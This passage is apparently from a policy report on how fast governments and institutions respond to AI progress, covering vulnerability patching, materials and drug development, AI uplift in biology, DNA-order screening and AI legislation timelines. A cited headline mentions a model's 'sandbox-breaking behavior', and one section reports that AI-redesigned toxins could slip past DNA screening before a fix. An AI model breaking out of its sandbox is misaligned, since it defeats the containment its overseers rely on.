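
| Interval | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of AI's time horizon on cyber tasks | 8 months (estimate of November 2025) | 4.7 months (February 2026), since exceeded | AISI |
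| OpenAI's first "High" launch to its first "Critical" model | – | Just under 7 months | OpenAI |
| Patch to first known attack, mean | 63 days (2018); −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) | Help Net Security |
| CVE record to known exploitation, median | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, mean | – | 2 weeks (May 2026) | Anthropic |
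| Time for an organisation to patch a flaw fully, median | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) | CyberScoop |
| CISA's limit for the most urgent flaws | – | 3 days | CERT/CC |
| Time for agencies to start meeting CISA's limits | – | 180 days | CyberScoop |

The two measures of attack speed differ by almost three months because they use different starting points, kinds of average and sets of flaws. Both can show a trend, but subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

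### The case that AI favours defenders

Defenders can search their own code before they release it, and once they have fixed a flaw and everyone has updated, no attacker can use it. If AI makes flaws easy to both find and repair, defenders could in principle remove them faster than attackers find them.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix them without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes and costing about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and supplied patches for 11 of them. This was good evidence that AI can write working patches quickly, but the competition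 did not require anyone to install them on a system that had to keep running.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model while withholding it from the public. Within about a month, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

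By July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger, because the number comes from a survey that only some partners answered.

Firefox also provides the best evidence on whether defenders can ever finish removing flaws. In November a Mozilla engineer said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, the newest model, Mythos 5.2, roughly doubled what its predecessor had found (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders need access to it before attackers get it, and they need to have dealt with the last model's findings by then.

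### Where the repairs get stuck

Most of the flaws found have not been repaired. Anthropic's October figures, reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, show about 135,000 flaws found and just over 9,300 patches released. That is one patch for every 14 or 15 flaws. A patch can fix several flaws at once, and not every flaw is urgent, but the gap is too large for either fact to explain much of it.

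The problem is worst in open-source software, where many maintainers are volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A low number was likely at that stage because the 90-day period had barely begun for many of the flaws. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were also dealing with large numbers of worthless bug reports written by AI.

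Several months later, recorded fixes still lagged far behind findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger grew by 11,813 findings, to 37,966, but recorded only 15 more fixes, for a total of 217.

That comparison makes the repair rate look worse than it is, because most of the findings are unchecked candidates. CNA reports that Anthropic's scanning had verified 5,500 open-source flaws by October. The 217 fixes are about 4% of those. The ledger probably omits some fixes, since VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic's work. Even if every one of those flaws had a patch, the share would be only 8%.

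Anthropic has since begun letting maintainers sign up for scans whose results they check themselves. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic but gives maintainers more work. Curl is a data-transfer tool that a vast number of other programs use. Of 34 published reports about it, its maintainers judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones. The other nine were awaiting assessment.

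Companies that fix their own code do much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool built on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, without having to report them to someone else and wait for a reply. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 206 flaws in June and 622 in July, both records. So AI does help people write patches faster when whoever finds the flaw controls the code and has staff to check the patch.

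But each new patch also gives system owners another thing to install. Suppose maintainers take 14 days to patch a flaw and a typical organisation takes 43 days to install the patch. If AI made the patch instantly, the whole process would take 43 days instead of 57, making it only 1.3 times as fast. Attackers would still have 43 days to study the patch while the organisation remained vulnerable. If they needed 30 days to prepare an attack, the organisation would be exposed for 13 days, but if AI cut their preparation to three days, it would be exposed for 40.

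No figures yet show AI shortening those 43 days. AI could help test patches and decide which to install first. Software that updates itself, as browsers do, largely avoids the delay. Neither helps much with a machine that can't be switched off or has no patch. Owners can protect such equipment in other ways, for example by cutting it off from the internet, but only if they know they have it. CISA's order therefore requires agencies to identify every system that outsiders can reach.

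### Who is slow

In cybersecurity, AI already helps find flaws faster than institutions can respond. Some organisations find them ten times faster than before, while patching had slowed even before these tools arrived. The damage has not grown to match, since the number of flaws attacked soon after publication stayed level through June. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly take that as support for relying on resilience. But they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best. After seven months of early access, most of the known flaws still had no patch, so the head start was too short for the people doing the patching.

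The slowest parties so far are the owners of systems and the overworked maintainers of open-source software. CISA issued its order nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is fast for a government. If the response lag is measured from that announcement to 7 December, it is eight months, and about three-quarters of that is the time agencies take to prepare as owners of computer systems.

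CISA's deadlines for fixing flaws bind only federal agencies. It can encourage hospitals, water companies and private firms to meet them, but can't force them to. Extending the deadlines to these organizations would generally require new legislation or action by each industry's regulators. Even then, a deadline would achieve little at a small hospital that has no security staff and can't afford to replace its equipment, unless funding came with it.

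## Materials and biotechnology: where experiments and trials set the pace

Someone has to make a newly predicted battery material or drug, test it and work out how to manufacture it before anyone can use it, whereas attackers can use a newly found software flaw the same day. If AI speeds up only the prediction, governments lose little of their warning time. Biological weapons may be an exception, since an attacker can skip most of the steps that make medicines slow to develop.

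### Materials: from prediction to product

A new material starts as a formula and a proposed crystal structure, the arrangement of its atoms. Chemists then try to make it, which can fail even if the compound would be stable once made. They check that the sample is what they intended and measure its properties. If these look useful, engineers must work out how to make tonnes of it at a consistent quality and an acceptable price, and customers such as battery makers run their own tests. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, puts the usual time from laboratory discovery to commercial product at 10 to 20 years.

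In 2023 AI greatly sped up the prediction step. Google DeepMind used GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal will be stable, to propose 2.2 million structures, and considered about 380,000 promising enough to try to make. Earlier work had identified about 48,000 stable crystals. But Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use.

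In the same year, researchers attempted the next step, making predicted compounds, at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders and took X-ray measurements of the products. The lab's developers reported that it made 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made a known compound in which different elements share the same positions at random. The prediction software had given each element a fixed position, so the known compound looked like a new one.

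The Berkeley team accepted that people could analyse the samples better but stood by its demonstration that a laboratory could run by itself. That seems fair, since the critics did not dispute that the robots had made the samples. But the dispute matters for the pace of research, because the robots could produce samples faster than the software could reliably identify them, and an expert still had to check them.

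### Faster laboratories

Laboratories like the A-Lab are called self-driving because software chooses each experiment using the results of the previous ones. *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026) describes the usual method. The software fits a statistical model to the measurements so far, uses it to predict the results of experiments nobody has run, and picks the experiment that should reveal the most about how to reach the goal. Robots run it, the software updates the model, and the cycle repeats. This saves time because robots work faster than people and the software needs fewer experiments to cover the same range of possibilities.

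The gains in throughput can be large. In July 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a system that makes semiconductor crystals in a continuous flow of liquid and measures them every half-second, without waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method. In a 2026 project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 worked with a robotic laboratory that tested over 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the cost of ingredients for a gram of a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422.

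That is a saving of about 40%, which is useful but much less than 36,000 experiments might suggest. Throughput measures how many experiments a laboratory can run, and many of the results may be of little value. Ten times as much data could lead to a better material ten times sooner, or only slightly sooner if the main difficulty is something the robots don't measure, such as how the material degrades over several years.

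Self-driving laboratories are also starting to handle materials they previously could not. Most labs that work with solid powders operate in open air, which rules out many compounds that react with air or moisture. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) presents a version of the A-Lab inside a sealed chamber, which its developers used to look for materials that conduct lithium ions and might suit solid-state batteries. Its experiments covered 19 metals, but the X-ray and electrical measurements were only semi-automated, so checking the samples still required people two years after the dispute over the first A-Lab.

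A company's records could show whether such tools bring products to market sooner. In November 2024, an economics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper that appeared to use such records, from a large company's materials laboratory with more than 1,000 scientists. The student claimed that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its removal from the public archive where the student had posted it. The episode is a reason to be cautious about other striking figures from companies whose records outsiders can't inspect.

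By the bottleneck formula, the overall gain may be modest. Suppose a material takes 15 years to reach the market, and chemists spend three of those years finding it and making the first samples. If a self-driving laboratory did this work ten times faster, the whole process would still take 12.3 years, so it would be only about 1.2 times as fast. AI may help with manufacturing too, but a factory still takes years to build.

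Governments have little reason to expect to fall behind as AI speeds up research on materials that have to be cheap and plentiful, because they can usually see a new factory years before its output matters. They may get much less warning of military uses, because an army that needs only a few kilograms of a material does not have to make it cheaply or persuade anyone to buy it.

### Medicines: how much time AI saves

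Drug development has better records of how long each step takes. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010) estimated in *How to improve R&D productivity* that a typical drug took 13.5 years. Researchers spent four and a half years finding a molecule that acted on a chosen biological target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and a year testing it in cells and animals. Phase I trials, which check the drug's safety in a small group of people, took a year and a half. Phase II trials, which test whether it works in patients and at what dose, took two and a half years. Phase III trials, which compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in a much larger group, took another two and a half years. Regulatory review and launch took a further year and a half.

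The AI-discovered drug closest to approval is either zasocitinib or rentosertib, depending on how much of the discovery AI must have done for a drug to count. Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a skin disease. Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* describes it as developed with AI. It has completed two Phase III trials, in which more than half the patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. One trial, with 1,108 participants, compared the drug with a placebo and with apremilast, an existing pill, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. In July, its maker, Takeda, still planned to submit the results to regulators, AJMC (2026) reported.

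But AI did not have to find zasocitinib's target. A competing drug that blocks the same enzyme had won American approval in 2022, as Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* notes. For rentosertib, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target as well as design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within three to four years of diagnosis.

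In Insilico's Phase IIa trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main aim was to test safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* gives an average gain of 98.4 millilitres for patients on the highest single dose, 60 milligrams once a day, and an average loss of 20.3 millilitres for those on the placebo. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients and the confidence intervals of the two averages overlapped. A larger trial could easily find a smaller effect or none.

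That larger trial has only just begun. Proffitt (2026) reported its launch in July in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The table below compares rentosertib's progress with the typical durations from Paul and colleagues. The first two figures for rentosertib are Insilico's own, and the third is the time from the start of Phase I in February 2022 to the start of Phase III.

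| Stage | Typical duration | Rentosertib | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 54 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Tests in cells and animals | 12 months | About 12 months | None |
| Phases I and II | 48 months | About 53 months | None |
| Phase III | 30 months | Began in July 2026 | Not yet known |
| Review and launch | 18 months | Not yet begun | Not yet known |

All the time saved so far was in discovery. If rentosertib's remaining stages take the usual time, it will have taken about 11 years instead of 13.5, so AI will have made the programme 1.2 times as fast. This may overstate AI's effect, because the typical durations date from 2010 and other companies may have become faster since. Insilico now says early discovery takes it 12 to 18 months, according to Pharmacally's *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Developed Rentosertib into Inhalation Trial*, but cutting that to zero would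 save at most another 18 months.

Trials are slow partly because diseases progress slowly. Phase III trials for pulmonary fibrosis commonly follow each patient for a year to see how quickly the lungs get worse, and a better AI model would not shorten that year. AI could help by finding suitable patients sooner or predicting which drugs will fail. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 80% to 90% of the AI-discovered drugs tested in Phase I had succeeded, well above the industry average. In Phase II, where a drug has to show that it works, only about 40% had succeeded, which is roughly the usual rate. The Phase II figure is based on about ten drugs, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

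Regulators have also tried to save time. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would phase out animal tests for some kinds of drug. In June it announced a voucher scheme, promising selected companies a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The vouchers could save up to 11 months, which is more than a faster version of Insilico's software is likely to save. Even so, rentosertib would still take about ten years. Regulators could cut that much further only by accepting shorter or smaller trials. They can do so in an emergency, as they did for Covid-19 vaccines, but for an ordinary drug they would be accepting more uncertainty about whether it works.

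Governments are in a much stronger position with medicines than with software, because a company must apply for permission before it tests a drug on people and again before it sells it. Regulators learn of each drug years before it reaches the public, so their recognition lag is close to zero. A flood of applications could still overwhelm them, but they would see it coming and could charge higher fees to pay for more reviewers.

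### Misuse skips the trials

None of these protections apply to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Such a person does not need to prove that anything is safe, obtain approval or find customers. They are slowed down by the difficulty of doing the laboratory work and getting the necessary materials. AI might make the laboratory work easier by giving untrained people advice they would otherwise need from an expert.

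AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, but answering such questions is different from carrying out the procedures. AI has also designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, in work published in *Science* in August 2026. These viruses infect only bacteria and may be useful in medicine.

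Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models had none of the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. They received no instruction apart from training in safety and in how to use AI.

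Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people with AI became less convinced over the weeks that AI was useful.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 19% of the people without AI to succeed. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further through most of the work, and they succeeded at growing cells, one of the tasks, about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4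 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

How reassuring this is about later models depends on why the participants failed. Better AI may not help much if they lacked manual skill, since people have to learn some techniques by watching and practising, but it may help a lot if the AI gave them bad advice. According to a digest by Homeland Security News Wire, the research organisations SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Developers have released several generations of models since the trial ended in August 2025.

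The trial also tested the wrong people for some purposes, because governments worry less about the average undergraduate than about the rare person with some training and a lot of patience. But Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real attempt. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, partly funded the trial. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and say that funders had no control over the design.

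AI developers also assess their own models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stricter safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their best models would help a novice cause serious biological harm. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic went further and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This does not contradict the trial, because Anthropic was describing a much newer model and capable groups rather than novices. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its own threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

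Physical experiments slow the gathering of this kind of evidence, just as they slow drug development. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published six months after they finished, by which time developers had replaced the models they had tested. A government that waited for a similar trial of each new model before acting would always be at least one generation behind. It makes more sense to put safeguards on the physical steps that any attacker must complete, whatever model they use.

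### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

One such step is getting the DNA. Researchers routinely order custom-made DNA from specialised companies, and some now have benchtop machines that make it. Many suppliers screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is, but most countries don't require this. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier that screens its orders, complains that competitors who don't can win customers by being cheaper and faster.

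In the autumn of 2023, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began to wonder whether AI could redesign a toxin so that screening software would no longer recognise it, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He and his colleagues tested this only in computer simulations and found that most of the redesigned versions might get past the software. They kept the problem quiet while they spent ten months working with others on a fix. DNA suppliers around the world received the fix before the team published its results in October 2025. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that the fix greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the original toxin.

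Ten months is a good result for an industry with no legal duty to act, but it is less reassuring when new AI models arrive every few weeks or months. The work began only because someone at Microsoft went looking for the problem, and the fix doesn't address suppliers that don't screen.

The US government had given those suppliers voluntary guidance on screening since 2010. In April 2024 the White House science office issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump revoked the order behind the framework in January 2025. On 5 May he signed a new order that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

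The office took 18 months. In a letter of June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) noted that more than 400 days had passed and asked whether a new framework existed. Meanwhile, suppliers didn't know what to prepare for. A stricter screening standard was due to apply from 13 October 2026 and would have required them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the standard.

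The White House published the replacement on 5 November, 15 months after the deadline. It is stricter than the old framework in several ways, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological threats. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening software instead of relying on suppliers' claims. New benchtop machines must block any sequence that approved software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

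The policy will take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order. In that time, Microsoft and its partners could have produced nearly three fixes like their first one. The comparison is a little unfair, because updating software is easier than writing a rule with penalties. But slow legislation doesn't explain the delay, because the science office needed no new law. It also had an earlier framework to build on and a deadline from the president. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* suggests a simpler reason, that the administration largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the same order gave the office 120 days to replace a policy on dangerous pathogen research. The White House did not publish its new policy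 on such research until July 2026.

Even when fully in force, the rule will bind only people who take federal research money, so privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. NIST's work also depends on funding that it may not get. Biosecurity experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the policy but raised further doubts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. She would put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic. Her proposal is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience.

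American rules also don't apply abroad, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks the rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. That would be much quicker than negotiating a treaty. It would work better if the rules covered the whole American market, since a supplier can ignore rules that apply only to customers it doesn't need.

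For misuse, then, governments can't count on the years of warning they get with medicines. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that they still had some time in 2025, but it doesn't show how much is left. Screening DNA orders works regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, and hardly anyone opposes it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined many DNA suppliers in calling on Congress to make it compulsory. A Senate bill from January would do so, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has a similar one. NTI hopes that Congress will pass a combined version early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that schedule, suppliers wouldn't have to screen every customer's orders until 2028 at the earliest, more than four years after Microsoft started looking for the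 gap.

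## How long governments take to make AI law

The White House took 18 months to replace its rules on synthetic DNA, even though it did not need Congress. For a new law, a legislature has to agree on the text first, and then companies and regulators need time to prepare. The table gives dates for some of the main AI laws, with separate rows for parts that take effect at different times.

| Law | First proposed | Adopted | In force | Main duties begin | First possible penalty | Months from proposal to duties |
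|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: first eight bans | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 | 45 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 51 |
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 | December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2028 | August 2028 | 87 |
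| EU AI Omnibus: ban on sexual deepfakes | November 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | December 2026 | 12 |
| US Take It Down Act: criminal ban | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 | 11 |
| US Take It Down Act: removal by platforms | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 23 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 |
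| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 |
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text, show that a duty under the Act can apply well before anyone can enforce it. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not fine them until a year later. The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, applied for six months before anyone could be fined for breaking them. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, argues that, contrary to the common view, authorities still lacked some powers to investigate at that point and would not have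 them until the Act's general start date in August 2026.

### Narrow laws and broad ones

The Take It Down Act became law 11 months after senators introduced it. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. The EU's AI Act took more than three times as long to adopt. It covers hiring, credit, policing, medical devices and much else, which gave many more industries and ministries a stake in its wording.

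China also moves faster on narrow measures. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules were in force by August. Rules on AI services that imitate human companions were published in draft in December 2025 and took effect on 15 July 2026. But the general AI law that China's State Council put on its legislative plan in 2023 had still not reached the legislature two years later. The fast measures came from an agency that answers to no elected legislature, so they are closer to an American agency's regulations than to an act of Congress.

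American states have been much more active than Congress. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about one in nine, so the states pass many laws partly because they introduce so many bills.

California's count also rises from 12 months to 23 if it runs from the first bill to the first duties. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

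Putting a law into effect often takes longer than passing it. New York spent about nine months on the RAISE Act, which resembles California's SB 53, and then allowed another year before it took effect. The EU will have spent 37 months deciding on the AI Act's high-risk duties and another 42 to 50 months preparing for them. SB 53 took effect only three months after the governor signed it, perhaps because it mostly requires a few large companies to publish and report things that several of them already tracked.

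### How ChatGPT overtook the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. A system for ranking job applicants was high-risk, for example, while most systems faced few or no requirements. Sorting by intended use does not work well for a general-purpose model, which can rank applicants, write software and draft letters.

EU member states were already completing a joint position on the AI Act that added duties for general-purpose systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A provider could avoid most of these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In June, the European Parliament proposed duties for the underlying models as well as the finished systems. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*,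 describe these models as one of the most controversial subjects of the negotiations, which ended with a 36-hour session in December.

The EU agreed on rules for general-purpose models about a year after ChatGPT appeared, but only because the AI Act happened to still be under negotiation. If the Act had passed in early 2022, as it might have in a faster legislature, the EU would have had to start again with an amendment.

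The EU took a year to agree on the rules, but that was only part of the response lag. It could first fine the developer of a model like ChatGPT's 44 months after ChatGPT's release, compared with eight and a half months in China. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 78-fold in 44 months.

### The training threshold

The negotiators also chose to identify the most dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

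The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced o1, a model that answers better when it has more computing power to work through a problem. This approach is known as inference scaling, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains why it undermines the Act's threshold. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats using ten times as much computing to run a model as equivalent to using about five times as much (10^0.7) to train it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, would then need about 27 times the usual computing on a task to perform like a model at the threshold. With 10,000 times the usual amount, it would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP.

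Ord adds that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, and that extra computing helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The extra computing is also expensive because the user pays for it again on every task. But techniques have improved since he wrote. Bengio and colleagues credit inference scaling with particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science over the year before their report.

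The threshold is hard to fix by adding the computing used to run a model. A regulator can classify a model once, when training ends, but the new total would depend on how each customer used it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's threshold still excludes inference, and that developers can also stay below it by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

The threshold also catches more models each year. A companion paper to Ansari's, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), estimates that the training computation of the leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a model that matches the leaders now will have a tenth of the training computation of the leading models of the day in 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecasts 103 to 306 by the end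 of 2028. The regulator may have to supervise many ordinary models while a smaller one that uses heavy inference falls outside the presumption.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and change the threshold without a new law. But the Act has no formula for updating the threshold, so the Commission has to notice when it is outdated and decide to act. These powers make the threshold less outdated than it looks, provided the Commission has the staff and the will to use them.

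### Hurrying to postpone

The EU moved much faster when it wanted to delay part of the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators separated these amendments from a larger package that also amends data-protection law, and fast-tracked them to finish before the August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

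Mondaq (2026) reports that a deal expected in late April slipped because negotiators disagreed about the rules for AI inside products. They reached agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Parliament and the Council approved the text in June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline and just over eight months after the proposal. A statement published by EEAS (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) quotes a minister from Cyprus, which led the Council's work, praising Europe's "unity, ambition and speed".

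Brussels acted this quickly to delay the Act's requirements by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and 24 months for those in products. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thinks the delay was inevitable because companies could not practically have met the original date. Many of the technical standards and guidelines on how to comply were still unfinished. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels used the Omnibus to buy time instead of fixing those demands.

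Besides postponing things, the Omnibus gave the AI Office wider powers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect this December, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Like the Take It Down Act, the ban deals with one harm that hardly any politician wants to defend.

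### Are American agencies slow?

Congress can pass a short law and leave the details to an agency, but the agency must then publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and issue a final version. If the rule would have a large economic effect, usually $100 million a year or more, the agency must also analyse its costs and benefits and send it to the White House for review. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that these steps had "ossified" rule-making. He thought agencies took so long over each rule that they avoided starting new ones.

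In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether procedural requirements stop agencies from acting in reasonable time. Using thousands of federal rules proposed between 1983 and 2006, they found that the requirements usually did not. Their later study of the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 also found little sign that procedures had seriously hindered rulemaking. Richard Pierce, a law professor, replied that most federal rules are minor, so we can learn little about the few important ones from data on all of them.

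Official figures give his view some support. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules it examined in detail had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average since 1981.

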